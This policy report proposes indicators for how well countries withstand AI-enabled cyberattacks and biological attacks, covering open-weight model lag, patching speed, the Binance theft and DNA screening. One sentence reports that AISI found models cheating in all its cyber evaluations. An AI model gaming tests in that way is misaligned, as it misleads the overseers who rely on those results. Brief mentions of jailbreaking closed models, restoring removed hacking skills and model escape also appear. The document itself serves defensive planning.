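Leading AI companies usually keep their best models on computers they control, where they can watch for misuse and cut off customers. Some months later, another company releases an open-weight model that is about as good, and criminals can run it unobserved and without its safeguards. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time in between an *adaptation buffer*, a limited period when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

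Toner's argument depends on the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falling over time, even as the very best models get more expensive to train. Bernardi and colleagues give the early example of GPT-3, which took at least an estimated $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Terrorists who want help attacking a power grid need only a model that is good enough for the task, whether or not a better one exists. Toner concludes that trying indefinitely to stop such abilities from spreading would be both invasive and ineffective, and that governments should concentrate on using the buffer well.

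For general ability, the buffer is now roughly two to six months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind by 3 December. The first figure is more useful for planning, because the buffer for that level of ability ended when the weights came out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier in the year, the research group Epoch AI put the average at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which is sympathetic to open models, gives about 4.4 months.

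The lag seems to be longer for hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index, though some of the scores rest on only a few tests. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave a range of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so the two results don't show whether the lag has grown since July.

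Developers can also hold back a particular skill. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the Chinese company Moonshot deliberately reduced that model's ability to write working exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break in) before releasing its weights. So a model can be two months behind in general and further behind at hacking, but people with the weights can retrain it, and it is unclear how hard it would be to restore the skill.

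Average scores can also make the buffer look longer than it is. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the previous version, Kimi K3, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, but completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. A criminal can also try ten times, for little money. AISI estimated that a full run on such a network cost about $46 with one open-weight model and $1.19 with another, against roughly $85 with the older closed models they resembled. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so a well-run hospital would be a harder target, though a badly run one might not be.

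The assessor then has to compare the buffer with the time preparation takes. A critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that ransomware gangs can change tactics in a week and hospitals can't. If a health service needs 14 months to give every hospital offline backups and the buffer is six months, some hospitals will be exposed for eight months. Toner suggests lengthening the buffer with better forecasts of which capabilities are coming and modest delays before open release. Three months' extra warning and a two-month delay would cut the exposure to three months. The health service could also start with the hospitals that have no others nearby to take their patients.

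These figures are a poor guide to some of the threats. Attackers may not have to wait for open weights, since they can sometimes trick a closed model into ignoring its safeguards, or steal it. Toner adds that a new technique could suddenly make models that have already been released much better at hacking. The estimates cover general ability and hacking, and AISI warns against applying its results to other capabilities, so the estimates give no deadline for preparing for biological attacks. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun. She also excludes loss of control from her argument. A model that escapes might be the newest one, still inside the company that built it, which would leave no buffer.

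### One threat or all of them

All this work covers one threat at a time, but a government might reasonably want to measure its general resilience instead. Gandhi and colleagues include some general indicators, such as income per head, tax revenue as a share of the economy and the impartiality of public services. The data usually exist already, and countries are fairly easy to compare. General measures also partly cover threats that nobody thought to write a chain for, which may be the ones that matter most.

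General scores mostly measure whether a country is rich and well governed, and a health ministry with a six-month buffer can change neither. A rich, well-governed country could also have no screening of DNA orders, with little effect on its general score. A ministry can use threat-specific measures to decide what to buy and by when, but the work has to be repeated for each new threat, and assessors will tend to choose threats they can easily imagine.

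It makes sense to assess resistance threat by threat, and the ability to absorb and recover service by service. Ransomware, a faulty software update and a flooded server room all leave a hospital without its records, so the assessor can measure once how the hospital copes without them and use the result for all three. The earlier links in the chains have little in common. Two-step logins, for example, don't help against a flood or a virus that infects people.

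A country that can afford only one assessment should probably begin with the service, but it would still need to look separately at biological attacks, because in an epidemic the records still work but nurses are off sick.

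## Indicators for AI-enabled cyberattacks

Cyberattack has the most data of the five shocks, because attacks happen every day and security companies count them as part of their business. Seven indicators would give a health ministry a reasonable picture of how well its hospitals would withstand AI-enabled hacking. The first measures the attackers' speed, and the other six measure the defence.

| Indicator | Definition | Who holds the data |
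|---|---|---|
| Time to exploitation | Days from publication of a software flaw to the first evidence of an attack that used it | Security companies and national cyber agencies |
| Time to patch | Days until half the affected systems have the fix | Companies that scan their customers' networks |
| Systems too old to patch | Share of critical systems whose makers no longer issue fixes | The organisations that own them |
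| Time to detect and contain | Days from a break-in to its discovery, and from discovery to shutting the intruder out | Firms that investigate break-ins |
| Tested recovery | Share of essential services that rebuilt from backups in the past year within a set time | Whoever ran the tests |
| Security staffing | Share of organisations with trained staff on call at any hour | Surveys and contracts |
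| Shared suppliers | Largest number of essential services that would stop if one supplier failed | Maps of what each service depends on |

Good figures exist for exploitation, patching and detection. For the other four, a government would mostly have to collect the numbers itself.

### From disclosure to attack

The time attackers take to exploit a flaw in widely used software is usually measured from the day the flaw is published in CVE, a public catalogue. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a study for the security company VulnCheck, counted 495 flaws first known to have been exploited in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to attack was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. But the share exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from about 29% to 23%, and the number exploited within a month held steady at roughly 200. Attackers seem to have got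 faster mainly with flaws that were already a few months old.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident response business Mandiant, gives a much more alarming figure. It puts the mean time to exploitation in 2025 at minus seven days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the fix was released. The two results are compatible because a few very early attacks can pull the mean well below the median. For example, if attackers exploit four flaws 5, 5 and 10 days after publication and 48 days before it, the mean is minus seven days and the median is plus five. Mandiant also counts from the release of the fix and sees a different set of attacks. The trend within one method is therefore more useful than the level. Google's own average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

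Counts of exploited flaws vary widely by source. For the first half of 2026, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* lists 239, while the official list of the US cyber security agency, CISA, has 82 and VulnCheck's has 495. The starting date used to measure how quickly flaws are exploited is also unreliable. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) that a vendor sometimes warns customers first, attacks follow, and the CVE entry appears last. In the data, this looks like an attack without warning, even though the defenders had been warned. The number of new CVE entries also grew by 45% in six months, which would make the typical exploited flaw younger even if attackers hadn't changed.

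These figures show little sign of AI so far. Garrity found 1,061 flaws that researchers had discovered with AI's help, and attackers had used only 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. He concludes that the danger has been overhyped relative to the evidence. This is good evidence that flaws found by AI are not unusually dangerous once someone has reported them. It is much weaker evidence about attackers who use AI to write attacks faster, because Garrity counted flaws by who found them, not by how the attacks were made. Exploitation also often comes to light months later, and more capable models have appeared since June.

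### The patching race

Once a fix exists, hospitals need to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. If half of the remaining exposed systems get the fix every *H* days, the share still exposed after *t* days is 2^(−t/H).

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives enough data to estimate the half-life *H*. Verizon, an American telecoms company, publishes the DBIR, a yearly study of data breaches. Abbasi's employer, the security company Qualys, supplied the study with more than a billion patching records. These records track flaws on CISA's list, counting each affected machine as a separate case. In 2025, 35% of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. Solving 2^(−28/H) = 0.35 gives an *H* of about 18.5 days for 2025, compared with about 15 for 2024.

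| Half the systems fixed every | Still exposed on day 1 | Day 5 | Day 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 98% | 89% | 63% |
| 18.5 days (2025 estimate) | 96% | 83% | 47% |
| 10 days | 93% | 71% | 25% |
| 5 days | 87% | 50% | 6% |
| 1 day | 50% | 3% | almost none |

Only the ratio of *t* to *H* matters, so if attackers become twice as fast, defenders have to halve *H* to stay as well protected as before. The table also shows that patching helps little against a very quick attack, because most systems are still vulnerable on day 1 unless *H* is down to about a day.

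The formula understates defenders' exposure in two ways. First, it assumes that everyone patches eventually, but Abbasi reports that 9% of cases, about 47 million, have no fix in prospect. With *H* at 18.5 days, the formula predicts that 3% of cases will still be open after 90 days, while a version that assumes 9% are never fixed, fitted to the same data, gives about 11%. Second, it starts counting when CISA lists a flaw, which CISA does because attackers are already using it, so somebody has been attacked before day 0.

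Faster patching can't stop a first attack that comes before the fix. If we take Garrity's 23% as the share of flaws attacked before the fix, and assume that the first attack on every other flaw comes on day 5, cutting *H* from 18.5 days to 5 would reduce average exposure at the time of the first attack from 87% to 62%. This is a smaller gain than the table suggests, but faster patching would still protect hospitals from criminals who copy the first attack later.

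Measured patching speed depends on what is timed. Abbasi gives a median of 9 days from detecting a flaw on a machine to closing it, while the same Verizon study, as quoted in the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, has the time to full resolution rising from 32 days to 43. Counting patches can make progress look better than it is. Organisations closed about 343 million cases within 28 days, up from roughly 216 million the year before, but the total caseload grew by 78%, so a larger share was left open. For a country, the share of systems still exposed on a fixed day is the most useful figure, because it includes the machines that nobody patched.

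The figures come from Qualys's customers, who pay to have their systems checked for flaws, so hospitals that don't may well be slower to fix them. Qualys also sells the automated patching that Abbasi recommends, though that is no reason to doubt the records.

### Setting a deadline

In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered federal civilian agencies to fix high-risk flaws first and let low-risk ones wait. For the most dangerous flaws, agencies have three days to fix the system, disable it or take it off the internet. *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that hackers' use of AI was part of the reason. According to *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026), the three-day limit covers flaws that attackers already use, that they can exploit automatically, that give them full control, and that are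 on systems exposed to the internet. Agencies have 180 days to comply, until 7 December 2026.

Three days is a demanding standard. At the 2025 pace, 89% of systems would still be exposed at the deadline, and fixing 99% of them in time would require an *H* of about 11 hours. Agencies can probably comply only because the order covers few flaws and allows them to disconnect a machine instead of fixing it. A health ministry that copied the rule should record disconnected machines separately, since a scanner that is off the network can't be hacked but may be of little use to radiologists.

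The deadline makes a good indicator because anyone can check what share of the affected systems were safe on day 3. It was in use by October, when CISA gave agencies until that Thursday to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that the extent of successful attacks was unclear at the time. An agency could meet such a deadline even if attackers got in on day 1, so it should also check for break-ins.

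### How fast the threat is growing

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete, measured by how long they take an expert, was doubling every 4.7 months. Two later models outpaced that estimate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, the limit was a task that takes an expert 16 minutes. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

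The estimate has held up fairly well when checked. Leaving out any one of the earlier models keeps the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated 5.7 months for the period since 2024 in a separate study with ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

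The level of AI cyber capability is much less certain than the trend. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the best models now solve nearly all of them. AISI also limits how much text a model can process per task to keep results comparable over time, which understates what a determined attacker could get out of the model. However, AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so the results may also overstate capability.

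Task length also doesn't measure speed of attack, and AISI warns that its results don't show how models would do against defended, real-world systems. If we pessimistically assume that the time attackers need halves whenever task length doubles, attacks that now come on day 20 would come on day 10 in under five months and on day 5 in under ten. If *H* stayed at 18.5 days, the share of systems exposed would rise from 47% to 69% and then 83%. To hold it at 47%, hospitals would have to cut *H* to about 9 days and then to under 5, but *H* rose last year.

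Garrity's medians suggest a much slower pace. If the median kept falling as it did from 120 days to 80 over roughly nine months, it would halve about every 15 months. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and both come from before most attackers had access to the strongest models. A sensible planner would probably prepare for something between this pace and the faster one, and check the exploitation figures every quarter.

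### Systems too old to patch

Patching speed is irrelevant for devices whose makers have stopped issuing fixes. Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* describes an order covering equipment, such as routers, that connects a network to the internet. Agencies had three months to list their unsupported edge devices and have 12 to 18 months to remove them.

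There is no comparable figure for a whole country's critical systems. Qualys's 9% figure is a rough substitute, but it probably includes machines that could be fixed as well as those that can't. A proper count needs the kind of inventory that auditors of the British government's IT systems have asked for, but organisations often don't know what they own.

A simple percentage would also mislead, because unsupported machines differ in importance. A hospital with 2,000 up-to-date computers and one unsupported device guarding its connection to the internet scores 99.95%, even though attackers may want that one device. Kutscher reports that spies deliberately choose such equipment, which usually lacks software to detect them. Counting the essential services that rely on at least one unsupported system would be better. That count can jump overnight when a maker ends support for a popular product,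 so an assessor should also list the dates when support will end over the next few years.

### Finding the intruder and rebuilding

The usual measure of detection is *dwell time*, the number of days an intruder is inside a network before anyone notices. Mandiant's median for 2025 was 14 days, up from 11. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who were hired as IT workers. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43%.

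Median dwell time can rise because monitoring has improved. If a country knows of three intrusions that lasted 5, 10 and 20 days, its median is 10. If better monitoring then uncovers two old ones that lasted 200 and 300 days, the median rises to 20, although the country has become safer. Kutscher thinks the actual rise probably reflects attackers getting better at hiding. The figures cover only the break-ins that Mandiant investigated, and sometimes nobody can tell when the intruder arrived. Some spying software stayed hidden for nearly 400 days on networks where the standard practice is to delete activity logs after 90 days. Assessors should report dwell time together with the share of intrusions that organisations found themselves and how long those organisations keep their logs.

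Containment time should be measured separately, from the first alert, however minor, to the moment when staff or software cut off the affected machine. Defenders now have much less time to respond. Criminals who specialise in breaking into networks often pass their access to a ransomware gang, and Mandiant reports that the median time for this handover fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A hospital that leaves a minor alert until Monday morning may have no chance to respond before the gang has access.

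Recovery is harder to measure than it used to be because ransomware gangs now attack backups too. Kutscher describes them deleting copies from cloud storage and attacking the systems that manage logins. The test worth recording is whether a hospital that has also lost its login system can restore its records from copies that nobody can alter. Supervisors who run cyber tests of banks could collect restore times in the same way.

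Short restore times at individual hospitals don't guarantee a fast national recovery, because hospitals may need the same specialists. If an attack disables forty hospitals, each needs a specialist team on site for three days to rebuild, and the country has four such teams, then only four hospitals can be restored at a time. The last would be back after 30 days, and the average wait would be 16.5 days. The country would miss any standard that required normal service within a fortnight, even though every hospital could pass its own three-day test.

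### Staff and suppliers

Counting a local government's security staff can give a misleading picture of how well it is protected against AI-enabled hacking. In a May 2026 letter published by Senate Democrats (2026), their leader, Charles Schumer, asked the Department of Homeland Security for a plan to help state and local governments defend against such attacks, and noted that small and rural places lack extensive security resources of their own. Many rely on a shared centre that monitors for attacks around the clock, and the department had suspended the centre's federal funding the year before. The letter comes from an opposition leader, so it isn't neutral evidence, but a county with no security staff and a good shared centre may be safer than one with two employees who work only office hours.

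Headcount also has to keep up with the work. The median organisation in Verizon's study faced about 50% more critical flaws than the year before. If a team can fix 100 flaws a month and 150 arrive, it will be 600 behind after a year, even if it loses no staff. Some programmes that pay people to report flaws have closed because they couldn't keep up with the reports. Backlog growth may therefore be a better measure of staffing than headcount, though a team can make its backlog look smaller by reclassifying flaws as minor.

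One indicator for shared suppliers is the largest number of essential services that would stop together if one supplier failed. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* reports that other companies' involvement in breaches is rising, but this doesn't measure how many services depend on each supplier. That count would help a ministry because average risk doesn't show how many services could fail at once. If forty hospitals each have a separate supplier with a 5% yearly chance of failure, about two lose service in a typical year, and their neighbours can take the patients. If they share one supplier with the same 5% chance, the average is still two a year, but all forty lose service at once in one year out of twenty and none do in the other years.

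A large supplier might be better defended than forty small ones. If its chance of failure is 2% a year, the average loss falls to 0.8 hospitals a year, and a ministry looking at averages would choose it. That could be a mistake if the country couldn't cope with losing all forty hospitals at once. The count can also miss shared dependencies one level down, such as when two apparently separate suppliers rent computers from the same cloud company.

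### What the Binance theft revealed

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denies it. By many of the indicators above, Binance had looked well defended. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the company had detected and stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks that year. If the theft was the only attack that succeeded, Binance stopped 57 out of 58, or 98%.

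One intrusion that Binance appeared to have contained was part of the same operation. In June Binance noticed that an engineer's computer was infected, replaced it and changed all the related credentials. Standard measures would count this as a detected and contained intrusion, but the intruders had already learned what the engineer did and whom he worked with. In the autumn they compromised another employee's computer, and this time the security software missed it. On 20 October they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to get control of two colleagues' machines.

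The dwell time depends on which of these events it is measured from. It is nine days from 20 October, several weeks from the second break-in, and about five months from June. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) uses the longest figure, which seems the fairest because it covers the whole period in which Binance could have stopped the theft. The patching indicators would have helped little, because Binance's account of the theft doesn't attribute it to a published flaw that someone was slow to fix.

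The theft was over too quickly for a person to step in. The thieves emptied the first five wallets within four minutes. But by 3 November, about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the stolen money, had been frozen or intercepted, and Binance promised to cover customers' losses. A hospital can't count on a similar recovery after an attack, because a cancelled operation can't be returned the way stolen money can.

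Binance has since rebuilt the AI tool, its access controls and the affected wallet system, and strengthened the checks on its wallet service. Those repairs suggest indicators that the list of seven lacks. One is how many other machines someone could control through a single employee's computer, including through any AI tool that employee can use. Another is whether anyone checks, after a break-in is contained, what the intruders could have learned. A hospital could measure the first indicator in an afternoon by listing what its AI assistants have permission to do, though the result will change whenever someone connects a new assistant.

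## Indicators for AI-enabled biological attacks

Assessors can count thousands of cyberattacks. But there are no known cases of anyone building a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper that staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wrote for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Assessors therefore have to measure the obstacles an attacker would face and how well a country would cope if someone overcame them.

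An attacker might ask an AI system for help, and would then almost always need DNA that a company makes to order. Once people start falling ill, health services have to notice the outbreak, develop tests, treatments and vaccines, and care for patients until those arrive. Most of the useful indicators have nothing to do with AI:

| Stage | Indicator | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Help from AI | Safeguards on high-risk biological AI tools; how much AI helps novices in trials | AI-enabled attacks |
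| Buying DNA | Share of orders and suppliers screened; share of test orders that suppliers stop | Any attack using synthetic DNA |
| Buying DNA | Share of AI-redesigned sequences that screening software flags | AI-enabled attacks |
| Detection | Coverage of wastewater and genetic monitoring; days and cases before detection | Any outbreak |
| Countermeasures | Days to a test, a treatment and a vaccine | Any outbreak |
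| Care | Days' supply of protective equipment; spare beds with staff | Any outbreak |

Indicators of defences that work against any outbreak are the easiest to justify to a finance ministry, because countries will need those defences for natural outbreaks even if no attack occurs. Rankings such as the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries' readiness for epidemics, already include many of these indicators.

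### Help from AI

Only 3% of biological design tools (AI models that design proteins and other biological parts) had safety measures in 2025, according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*. That figure includes many tools that are probably harmless. The same article describes a more useful study, in which RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, sorted the tools by risk. They found 13 that needed immediate action, eight of which are open-source. Nobody can recall an open-source tool, so better safeguards on new tools would not reduce the risk from those eight.

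For general-purpose models, the most direct measure is a trial that compares the laboratory work of novices with and without access to AI. Written tests of a model provide only indirect evidence. In an eight-week trial of 153 novices, co-funded by Sentinel Bio, models from mid-2025 gave no substantial help with the full set of tasks needed to make a virus, but the novices with AI did better than the others on 16 of 17 individual tasks. Such trials are slow, and companies have replaced the tested models several times since. A ministry should probably treat the result as the least that AI adds today.

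### Who screens DNA orders

Many DNA suppliers check who the customer is and screen each order for *sequences of concern*, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Estimates of these suppliers' share of the trade range from about 10% to 80%, depending on what is counted.

The high figure for gene synthesis screening comes from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members screen voluntarily and hold an estimated 80% of the market. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, infers that about one order in five goes unscreened. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, repeats the estimate. For the low figure, *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers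 have publicly identifiable screening.

Neither figure is the share of orders screened, because some companies outside the consortium also screen, and some may do so without announcing it. For security, the share of suppliers that screen matters more than the share of the market they cover, because an attacker can choose whom to order from. IFP's 2030 target is therefore for more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers.

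It may seem that a single careless supplier would undo all the others' work. IFP disagrees, on the basis of a model that follows a would-be attacker through repeated attempts. A simplified version shows how it works. Suppose the attacker picks suppliers at random, and each order has a chance *f* of being flagged, which is the share of suppliers that screen multiplied by the share of dangerous orders they catch. After a flagged order, the police stop the attacker with probability *r*. Otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance of eventually getting the DNA is (1 − f) / (1 − f(1 − r)). If screening catches 90% of dangerous orders and *r* is 50%, the results are:

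| Suppliers that screen | Chance that the attacker eventually succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 95% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 18% |

Raising screening coverage from 10% to 20% barely helps, but each further increase helps more than the one before. IFP's fuller model also finds that patchy screening achieves almost nothing and that the benefits grow quickly once coverage passes 50–60%. If *r*, the share of flagged orders that someone reports and investigates, is zero, the attacker always succeeds eventually, however good the screening. That share should therefore have its own indicator.

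The result also depends on the attacker not knowing which suppliers screen. IFP wants governments to preserve that uncertainty, but using the count of 69 as an indicator rewards companies for making their screening public. A ministry could instead collect the names in confidence and publish only the total.

### How well screening works

*Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of six screening tools on 999 short sequences, about half of them from regulated pathogens. Every tool flagged at least 95% of the dangerous sequences and classified at least 97% of all the sequences correctly. The test was fairly easy because NIST wanted unambiguous examples. The tools raised false alarms on about 1% of the harmless sequences. At that rate, a supplier with 100,000 harmless orders a year would get 1,000 false alarms. Laird and colleagues warn that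 this extra work could cause tired staff to miss a dangerous order.

The measure most specific to AI is how well screening software detects sequences that AI has redesigned. According to a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, updated tools flagged all but roughly 3% of these sequences in tests. IFP notes that the AI design tools in that research dated from around 2023. Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026), in the Sentinel Bio post *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, warn that AI agents may have made many current screening procedures inadequate unless they are updated further. Any report of a 97% detection rate should therefore give the date of the AI used in the test.

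Suppliers did far worse than the software. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which only 2 of 38 suppliers, or 5%, stopped the order. Even allowing for the small sample, a true rate above about 16% would be hard to reconcile with that result. Among members of the consortium, 1 of 13 stopped it. IFP, whose target is 90%, says people hotly debated the test's methods but that unpublished studies involving industry and government support its general conclusion. If that conclusion holds, the 80% market share is a very weak measure of how much protection a country has.

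Better data are hard to get. *Screening State of Play*, a survey of the industry, contacted 56 suppliers and other organisations, but only 18 gave an interview or written answers. Fourteen of those were consortium members and another was the consortium itself, so the companies least likely to screen are largely missing. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a plan by an American research consortium to test suppliers' whole screening process in 2024 and 2025, including how they check customers. IFP says the unpublished studies, one of which involved EBRC, have been withheld partly to avoid exposing weaknesses. That justifies withholding the details, but a regulator could still publish one detection rate a year, without names or methods.

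The United States may soon have a pass rate for DNA suppliers' screening. Under a policy of 5 November 2026, NIST will test screening software and suppliers, whereas the previous framework let suppliers vouch for themselves. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that people with federal life sciences funding will have to buy DNA only from certified suppliers, and that the policy will be in full force in October 2027. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which let laboratories make DNA without ordering it from a supplier. But it doesn't cover privately funded buyers, and NIST's work depends on funding. A high pass rate among certified suppliers would be little evidence of how well companies that never applied screen their orders.

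A supplier could catch every dangerous order by refusing anything unusual, but this would harm research. IFP therefore adds a target that DNA should stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy. It cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, on orders that typically cost $70 to $210. Alongside the detection rate, assessors could record how long legitimate orders are delayed and the share of them refused.

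### What a week is worth

The next indicators measure how soon anyone would notice an attack if prevention fails. Wastewater monitoring looks for genetic traces of disease in sewage, including from people who haven't seen a doctor. The usual indicator is coverage, the share of the population whose sewage a laboratory samples, but speed matters as much. On average, an infection enters the sewers half a sampling interval before the next sample. With weekly samples and five days of laboratory work, the average delay is 3.5 + 5 = 8.5 days. With daily samples and one day of work, it is 1.5 days.

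The faster system finds the outbreak seven days sooner. If cases double every four days, the outbreak will be 2^(7/4), or about 3.4, times as large when the slower system finds it, for example 1,000 cases instead of about 300. If contact tracers can follow up at most 500 cases, finding it earlier could determine whether they contain it.

| Cases double every | Reduction in cases from detecting 7 days sooner |
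|---|---|
| 2 days | 11.3 times |
| 4 days | 3.4 times |
| 7 days | 2 times |

The gain lasts only if the response also starts sooner, so a government that takes an extra week to decide what to do loses all of it.

Coverage figures can hide gaps too. Many rural homes aren't connected to a sewer, so wastewater monitoring doesn't cover them, and a laboratory that tests only for known viruses may miss an altered one. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample can detect pathogens nobody was looking for, but it costs more. For AI-enabled attacks, assessors should separately count the people whose samples get this broader analysis.

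The 7-1-7 standard for speed calls on public health agencies to detect an outbreak within seven days, notify the authorities within one, and begin the main response within seven more. Days from first case to detection can mislead when the outbreak is deliberate, because an attack can infect many people at once. Suppose a country's surveillance detects any outbreak at about 300 cases, and cases double every four days. A natural outbreak that begins with one person takes 33 days to reach that number, while an attack that initially infects 30 people takes 13. The surveillance is equally good in both, but looks much faster in the second. Measuring the number of cases at detection avoids this problem.

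### Days to a vaccine

In 2021 the British government, which then chaired the G7, backed a goal of having tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. For COVID-19, the World Health Organization published a test protocol two days after scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. Counting from the same date, it took 157 days for a large trial to show that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths, and 326 days for Britain to authorise a fully trialled vaccine. Counting from the declaration of an international emergency on 30 January would shorten the last figure to 307 days, so countries need to agree on a starting date before comparing results.

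Vaccine authorisation is too early an endpoint for measuring response time in most of the world. IFP notes that low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate vaccine coverage. A ministry would learn more from the number of days until half its own population is vaccinated.

Even 100 days is far too long to wait for a vaccine without other measures. If cases kept doubling every four days, they would double 25 times in that period, a 33-million-fold increase. If distancing and protective equipment lengthened the doubling time to 20 days, an outbreak of 300 cases would reach about 9,600 after 100 days, but about 24 million after 326. Assessments of preparedness therefore need to consider the vaccine goal together with the measures that slow the spread.

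### Masks and beds

Days of supply at epidemic rates of use, counting only unexpired stock, is a better indicator for protective equipment than the total in stock. A country with 60 million respirator masks has a 200-day supply if its health workers use 300,000 a day, but a 20-day supply if an epidemic raises that to 3 million. To last until a vaccine arrives on day 100, it would need 2.4 million new masks a day, from its own factories or from countries that may have stopped exporting them. Daily domestic production should therefore be reported alongside days of supply.

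Hospital surge capacity, the number of extra patients hospitals can take, depends mostly on staff. Suppose a country has 5,000 intensive care beds, 4,000 of them occupied, and enough nurses for all 5,000. If a fifth of the nurses fall ill, the rest can staff only the 4,000 occupied beds, but an inventory would still show 1,000 free. While cases double every four days, doubling the number of spare beds makes them last only four days longer, about the same gain as detecting the outbreak four days sooner. Pandemic exercises can test whether hospitals could open the beds they report.

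### Asking forecasters

None of these indicators measures the probability of an attack. Expert forecasting comes closest to doing so. Organisers ask each expert for the probability that a precisely defined event will happen by a given date, and usually report the median. They can also ask how that probability would change under certain conditions, such as if a safeguard were adopted, to estimate how much the safeguard would reduce the risk.

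*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, collected forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 *superforecasters*, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

| Condition | Median expert's estimate of annual risk |
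|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |

According to these figures, the safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds. The table shows one of several reasons to doubt this. An AI system that enabled half of non-experts to make a virus should be at least as alarming as one that does well on a test, yet its median risk estimate is lower. The experts may have been thinking about different things in each case, or their estimates may be imprecise.

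The forecasters also underestimated the pace of AI. Most experts thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, months after they answered. By their own reasoning, the relevant figure is therefore closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%. It may be somewhat lower than 1.5%, because someone asked to imagine AI reaching that level early may also have imagined faster progress in everything else.

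The safeguarded scenario may also be too optimistic. It assumed that the best models would be closed, but open-weight models now follow them within months. If the experts also pictured DNA screening that mostly works, the test in which suppliers stopped 5% of orders suggests that a legal requirement alone would fall well short of that.

A second estimate, from GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, points the same way. It combines historical cases, expert opinion and the frequency of comparable events. It concludes that if AI greatly helped science graduates, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. This implies about 1.4 million deaths in an average epidemic of this kind. The agreement is mildly reassuring about the method, but both estimates rely partly on expert opinion, so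 they could share the same mistakes.

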